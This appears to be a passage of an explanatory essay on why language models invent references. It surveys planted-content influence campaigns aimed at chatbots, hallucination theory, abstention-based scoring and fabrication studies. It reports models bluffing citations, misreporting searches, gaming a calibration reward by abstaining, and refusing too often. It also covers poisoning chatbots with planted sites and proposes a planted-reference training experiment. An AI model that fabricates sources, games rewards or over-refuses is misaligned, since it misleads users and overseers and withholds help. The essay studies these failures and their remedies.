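The Russian campaigns may not have matched its success. Search engines can find a lot of genuine reporting about Ukraine's president or the German economy, which makes it harder for a false page to dominate the results. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, also doubts that copies of Wikipedia can last, because they lack the editors to keep them up to date, although a copy that only has to last until an election may not need many editors.

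Campaigns like these would probably work best on subjects with few other sources. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, worries most about smaller languages, for which AI companies may have too few specialists to spot manipulative sites. This could make Armenian a better target than English, though the three copied sites Bloomberg found were in Russian.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could choose claims that appear only on the planted sites, ask several chatbots about them in each language, and record how often the answers repeat the claim and cite the site. They could repeat the questions with web search turned off to see whether the models had learned the claims in training. Similar questions about false claims that nobody had planted would show how often chatbots agree with any falsehood that is stated confidently.

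Israel, like Russia, is interested in chatbots' answers. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a project documented in American filings on work for foreign governments, including a $900,000 invoice from an advertising agency working for Israel. The filings describe the material as factual and "source-supported". Paying for favourable material is different from inventing a source, and the public filings let readers find out who paid, but a chatbot that quotes the material may not mention this.

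### Do false references return through training?

Bixonimania spread too quickly for training to explain its first appearance in chatbots. But false references might also enter later models through training data, in which case turning off web search would not remove them. Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will learn today's invented references and put them into new papers, because developers often train models on the same open-access papers in which the audit found such references.

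They did not test this. They cite work by Shumailov and colleagues on models trained repeatedly on generated text, but that is a much more extreme condition than a literature in which fewer than 2% of references are invented. They do show that false records are growing in number. Since 2024, references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar have risen steeply in all four of their collections.

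*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) gives some support to Tay's doubt that such rare errors can influence a model. GPT-4.1 again recalled references almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. "Education governance and datafication" had 43 citations, spread over at least 30 versions, and most invented references probably appear far less often.

But a false reference can influence a model that does not remember its every detail. Its influence depends on how often the false title follows its supposed authors' names, rather than on its share of all training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text contains 243 references naming Williamson and Piattoeva as authors, of which 200 are to their real joint work and 43 to the false paper. The false references are a negligible part of the whole text, but they are 43/243, or 18%,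 of the references naming that pair. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would produce the false title about one time in six when citing them together. Real models learn rare patterns much less well, so the true figure would be lower, but it need not be negligible.

Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* describes a possible example. The phrase is nonsense, but AI models treat it as a real technique. Genuine text hardly ever contains "vegetative electron", so a model that has written those words has little basis for ending the phrase differently. A model is less likely to repeat an invented reference on a busy subject, where it has seen many real ones. Models have also learned Claude's stock names for experts from text Claude wrote, though those names recur far more often than any single reference.

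Freethink also mentions that Google's AI recommended putting glue on pizza, advice that 404 Media traced to a Reddit post. This is weaker evidence about training, because Google's AI summaries draw on search results.

Tay suggests checking whether well-known false references from the past appear in models' answers more often than expected. Elsevier's "The art of writing a scientific article" is a good candidate, because authors had cited it more than 500 times before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot cannot have invented it. The expected rate is hard to determine, because a model might produce such an obvious title by chance or know it from articles exposing the mistake.

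A controlled experiment would avoid both problems. Researchers could write 400 plausible false references on narrow subjects and add 200 of them, chosen at random, to a model's training text. Some would appear once, some 50 times and some 1,000 times, and some would vary in journal and year as Williamson's did. With web search off, the researchers would ask the model many times for sources on all 400 subjects. The 200 unused references would show how often the model produced such titles by chance. If it produced the planted ones no more often, even at 50 copies, Tay would be right about ordinary false references. A clear difference at 50 copies would support Zhao and colleagues. The researchers should also ask the model whether each reference is real, because it might confirm a false paper that it would never produce unprompted.

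The main obstacle is scale. A university could run this experiment on a small model, but large models generally memorise more, so a negative result would not settle the question for commercial chatbots. Companies could use a large model, but might not want to sell it afterwards.

Bixonimania allows an easier, partial test. Researchers could turn off web search and ask about the disease, comparing models whose training data ended before March 2024 with models whose data ended between summer 2024 and early 2026. If only the later models connected the word with eyelids and blue light, they must have learned the connection in training. Models with more recent data would be less useful, because they may also have learned that the disease is a hoax.

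## Training models not to invent sources

Removing every false reference from the training text would not stop language models from inventing new ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones, and that the usual tests then reward it for guessing. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

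"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes an example of an invented reference. Three chatbots, none of which searched the web, each gave a plausible but wrong answer when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek's chatbot placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, but Kalai wrote it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

### Why accurate training text still leads to errors

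Developers first train a model to imitate a huge body of text (pretraining), then adjust its behaviour (post-training). The argument about pretraining concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but no rule connects a person's name to a birthday.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate how often the next observation will be new. Here that share is 20%, so about 20% of birthday statements in further text of the same kind would be about people whose birthday the model had never seen. If the model imitates the text well, about 20% of its own birthday statements will also be about such people. It has no way to work out their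 birthdays, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

The 200 birthdays seen only once matter to the proof because they indicate how many birthdays are missing from the text. The model can get those 200 right, but in practice it may fail to retain a fact it has seen only once, which would add to the errors.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result, which connects writing false statements with failing to recognise them. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are random errors of the same kind. A simple program sorts the list by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then:

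model's error rate ≥ 2 × share of the list sorted wrongly − (true answers ÷ possible errors) − calibration gap

The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities, taken together, differ from the frequencies in the training text. It is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is also small for facts such as birthdays, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones. When both are small, if the program sorts 10% of the list wrongly, at least about 20% of what the model writes on the subject will be false.

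This result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it imitates human writing poorly, and pretraining rewards imitation. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, even though no model will ever answer every question correctly.

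### How well this explains invented references

The birthday argument does not apply to most published papers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the original version of the argument and notes this exception. Authors want their papers to be noticed, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, a university web page and several indexes. If nearly every paper appears more than once in the training text, few are missing from it, and a model has no statistical need to invent titles.

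Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may instead have too little capacity, because their parameters have to store much besides article titles. Niimi's results fit this explanation, because GPT-4.1 recalled only heavily cited papers almost word for word and evidently did not retain many others that appeared several times in its training text.

Better memory would not help a model when the source requested does not exist. The staff in Tromsø asked ChatGPT for the sources of a text that had none, and a lawyer may ask for a precedent that no court has set. In such cases, the right reply is that the model cannot find a source.

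The theory also defines facts in an unusual way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement is a fact if it belongs to the collection of documents from which the training text comes. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, and a model that copied the false Williamson reference from a journal article in its training data would not be hallucinating. The 2025 paper discusses such errors separately, as something likely to push error rates above its minimum.

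### How to make guessing unprofitable

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, more than "I don't know". Of ten prominent tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer containing falsehoods. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has reason to train a model that always guesses.

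Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deduct points for errors. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error scores −t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering improves the expected score when this value is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling the common term leaves p > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence p exceeds the threshold t. The table applies this rule to a citation with a model confidence of 60%.

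| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for giving the citation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Give it |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Give it |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Say "I don't know" |

At a threshold of 0.9, one false citation cancels nine correct ones. That seems reasonable for a court filing, while someone looking for reading suggestions might accept 0.5. Because the instructions state the threshold, testers can try several thresholds on the same model. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those right.

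Topaz and colleagues' results show how much the scoring matters. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of their requests for a reference and fabricated 10.2%, so it was right on at most 37.7%. The average model fabricated 55.4%, so it was right on at most 44.6%. Under ordinary grading, the average model could score up to 44.6 points per 100 requests and Claude up to 37.7, so the average model could beat Claude. With a threshold of 0.5, Claude would score up to 27.5 and the average model no more than −10.8. With a threshold of 0.9, Claude would also score below zero, so it answered too often for that standard.

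Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers, rather than leaving this to a separate test of hallucination, because a developer can do badly on a specialised test and still top the rankings. Some human exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, including entrance exams for Indian engineering colleges and older versions of the American SAT.

References fit the scheme imperfectly because they have several parts. Suppose a model is 95% confident of each of five details and its errors are independent. Its confidence in the whole reference is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At a threshold of 90% it should not give the full reference, but it could give the title and first author, since its confidence in those two together is just over 90%. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude. That sorting would penalise a wrong page number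 as heavily as an invented court ruling.

### Objections and later experiments

Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". The paper shows that a test-taker gains by guessing, but it does not measure how much public tests influence how companies train their models. Anthropic released Claude, which often abstains, while most tests still gave no credit for abstaining, and this is some evidence against a strong influence. Changing the tests may therefore help without being the only solution, despite the paper's claim that it is.

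A threshold also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. *CalibraRL* (2026) examined a system that answers from retrieved documents and found an average gap of about 32 percentage points between its confidence and accuracy. Many of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.75 would have let them through. Post-training may make confidence less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model by rewarding good answers.

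*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models also repeat common human misconceptions, so not every wrong answer is a guess. A model that has read the same false claim many times may be highly confident of it, and a penalty for guessing would not stop the model from repeating it.

Early experiments with rewarding abstention are encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 30%. At a reward of 0.95, the model should decline almost everything.

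Models can also exploit a badly designed reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training small models to state how confident they were in each answer. Under some of the reward formulas, a deliberately wrong answer with very low stated confidence could earn more than an honest attempt. Two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, learned to exploit this, mostly by saying "I don't know", which counted as a wrong answer. Their accuracy fell as they abstained more often. A logarithmic formula designed to prevent this did not produce the same behaviour.

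### Fabrication rates without search

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested ten models from six companies, all working from memory, and checked 69,557 references against three databases. The prompts covered structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. The study counted a reference as hallucinated if no record scored at least 80 out of 100 for combined similarity to its title, authors and year. It then repeated the count with a looser cut-off of 65.

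| Model | Hallucinated, strict matching | Hallucinated, looser matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

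The looser figures probably measure invented works more accurately. A second model with web search checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found 71 of them genuine. References in that score range make up 58.3% of those classed as hallucinated in the strict count.

In another respect, the table makes models look better than they are. The strict rate was 55.0% for requests for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for requests for recent ones, but only 41.7% across all references, so the total must include references from other prompts. Those prompts presumably supplied a list of papers and told the model to choose five, which is much easier than recalling them. The effect could be largest for GPT-5-mini, which gave 3,555 references, fewer than half as many as GPT-4o-mini, so a larger share of them may have come from the supplied lists.

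The instructions for recalling papers also included two that could conflict, "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and "List at least 8 papers". A model that was confident in only three papers could not follow both. A researcher who asks a chatbot for ten sources creates the same problem.

The study found no invented references in 3,030 control responses and concludes that models invent them only when asked for references. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows only that they followed the instruction. Topaz had not asked for a new reference when a chatbot added one to his commentary.

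Models did worse on subjects with less written about them online. The strict rate was 26.6% in language technology and AI and 50.1% in structural engineering. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also describes a 2025 experiment in which Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o about mental health. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

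For comparison with older models, the study cites Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. These figures and the later ones can't be read as a trend, because the requests and definitions differ. Comparisons within the ten-model study are safer, and they show both improvement and decline. OpenAI's newer small model did much better than its predecessor, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 under either cut-off. The study left out the largest models from each company.

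### What changes when models can search

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full references in BibTeX, a format that reference software reads. The test therefore measures whether a model gets the details of a real paper right, not whether it invents papers.

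The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different paper or version, and most of the remaining errors were partly right. Omissions are much less harmful than inventions because the reader can see the gap. Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was.

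| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| New, 2025–2026 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

These figures overstate the accuracy of the author lists because the scoring checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt had supplied. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, the share of author lists counted as correct fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

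The models failed even though they searched for 97.4% of the papers, and GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources for each one. Rao and Callison-Burch think the models still relied heavily on memory. Some new papers may also have had incomplete records online, but Gemini's much better result suggests that the details were often available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so the ranking may have changed.

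### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | Errors it should reduce | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding abstention | Guesses made with low confidence | Confident errors, including false claims learned from training text |
| Training models to report their errors | Inventions that leave some trace in the model's internal activity | Errors without such a trace, and errors in answers whose reports nobody reads |
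| Retrieval | Non-existent works | Wrong details, misread sources and false records among the search results |
| Writing identifiers only | Non-existent works and wrong details | Unfaithful citations, invented quotations and fake papers with genuine records |

Developers can train a model to report its own errors. After the model answers as usual, they ask it to list anything in the answer that it made up or could not support. A grader compares this report with the facts and rewards the model if the report is accurate. The reward for the original answer has to stay the same whatever the report reveals, or the model would gain by hiding its mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI tried this approach in 2025 with a version of GPT-5 and called the reports "confessions".

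References suit this training well because software can check most of them in a database. The approach also has some basis in how models work, since Chen and colleagues could partly separate true details from false ones by examining a model's internal activity. The lawyer in *Mata* asked an ordinary chatbot whether its source was real, but nobody had rewarded that chatbot for admitting an invention, as this training does.

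Invented references can also be filtered out without training, by keeping only those that a model repeats or that several models give. In the ten-model study, 88.9% of references that a model gave at least twice in three attempts matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once. If three or more models gave the same title, 95.6% matched. But these figures probably include references chosen from supplied lists, where models would naturally pick the same real papers, so the check may work less well for references from memory. It would also discard many real but obscure papers, and it could accept a predictable invented title such as "Education governance and datafication", which models seem to have produced repeatedly.

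Retrieval gives the model documents to work from, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it does not change the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing and the grading gives no credit for saying so, inventing a source is still the better strategy. Developers therefore need to reward abstention in systems with search too. A false reference repeated across the web can also mislead these systems.

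The fourth remedy is the design that Tay describes, in which the model writes only a label for each retrieved paper and ordinary software supplies the full reference. The model then cannot misspell an author's name or invent a journal, but it can still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not support. The design would also have allowed citations to the preprint about bixonimania, which had a genuine identifier. The same approach could cover quotations if the model marked where a passage begins and ends in a retrieved document and software copied the words. That would have prevented a summary from appearing as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, provided the system had a reliable transcript of his speech.

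Rao and Callison-Burch tested a similar design. Their program, clibib, takes an identifier and fetches the publisher's record without using a language model. The models then revised their earlier references against those records. The share of entirely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision made only 0.8% of the previously correct details wrong.

The true benefit is probably smaller. The program looked up each paper mainly by its known web address or identifier, which an ordinary user may not have. Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build much of their answer key, so its records were likely to agree with the key. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves, the share of correct details rose only from 80.9% to 85.3%. The models still wrote the final references, so they could miscopy or ignore a record. The revision corrected about 58% of references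 with one or two wrong details, but only two of the 14 that mostly described a different paper.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the document in October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. An invented reference can breach all three parts, because it presents a guess as knowledge, hides the uncertainty, and may suggest that the model looked something up when it did not.

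Another of the values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. In the request for eight papers, the user almost certainly wants real ones, so a model that can supply only three should give those three and say why, rather than follow the instruction literally and invent five more.

The reorganisation may change little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Examples about citations should include difficult cases, such as a user who insists on a source after the model has said it cannot find one.

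Anthropic has a similar document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge when it does not know something and to be calibrated, which means expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. A model that followed this rule would present a reference it was 60% sure of differently from one it was certain about. The honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, so Claude is not lying when it writes a story or argues an assigned side in a debate.

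Both documents describe aims, and a company with the right aims can still train a model that doesn't meet them. Tests of what models do when they have no source are better evidence of honesty than either document.

### Is an invented source a lie?

A person lies by stating something they believe to be false, usually to deceive. It is debatable whether language models have beliefs. Some researchers avoid the question by comparing what a model writes with its training data. Kalai and Vempala describe a distinction that Evans and colleagues drew in 2021, under which a statement is factual if it agrees with the world, while a model that contradicts its training data "may be said to *lie*".

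This definition is too broad for references. If the training text contained only facts, every falsehood would count as a lie, including a wrong birthday from a model whose training text never included the right one. It is more useful to ask what information was available to the model when it wrote the reference.

If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished the false reference from a true one, "mistake" seems the right word. If there were signs of low confidence and the model wrote the reference without any warning, it was closer to bluffing, the word Kalai and colleagues use for students who invent exam answers. The case for calling it a lie is strongest when a search has returned nothing and the model writes that it found a source, because the conversation then contains the evidence that the statement is false.

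These cases need different remedies. Better retrieval can correct a mistake by supplying the missing information. Scoring that penalises errors discourages bluffing. When a model misreports its own search, software can compare the claim with the search record, which is easier than working out what the model believed.

A person who publishes an invented reference is harder to excuse than the model that produced it, because they could have looked it up. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing has broken a duty to the court, whether the model lied, bluffed or made a mistake.

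### Fiction and placeholder text

Users sometimes want a model to invent a source. A novelist may need a scholarly footnote for an imaginary historian, and a teacher may want a false reference for students to catch. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training should stop models from producing confident falsehoods, except in fiction. This exception also covers Brzozowski and Chung's prompts, which asked for imaginary experts.

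Placeholder text is riskier because the author intends to replace it and may forget. Elsevier's example of how to format a reference received hundreds of citations, though nobody meant to deceive anyone. Hancock's notes reminding himself to add citations led to false ones in the Minnesota case. A realistic placeholder looks the same as a real reference once someone copies it into another document.

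Models could avoid most of this harm by making placeholders obviously unusable. "[Add a source for this claim]" marks where a citation belongs as well as a plausible author, title and journal would, and an editor will notice it. If a user needs a realistic example, the model can use a title such as "Example Article Title" and leave out the identifier. Invented sources in a novel need more convincing details, but few people will rely on them for medical evidence.

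### The cost of refusing too often

A model that always says "I don't know" never invents a source, but it is useless. A well-calibrated model will decline most often on obscure subjects, where researchers most need help finding papers.

Systems sometimes abstain unnecessarily. *CalibraRL* looks at questions that a system sometimes answered and sometimes met with "I don't know". If most of its answers to a question were correct, it probably did not need to abstain. *CalibraRL* proposes giving a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the system usually answers well.

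A model that often refuses to answer can still invent sources when it does answer. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered only 47.9% of the time and fabricated 10.2% of its responses. If both figures are shares of all responses, about 21% of the references it gave were fabricated. Users might trust those references more because the model refused so often.

A model can often help without giving a reference, by naming researchers who work on the subject, suggesting search terms or recommending a database. Some of that advice may be wrong too, but a bad search term wastes a few minutes of the user's time and doesn't end up in a reference list. If the model can produce only a vague description of a paper, it can give that description, leave out the volume and page numbers, and add that the user should find the paper before citing it.
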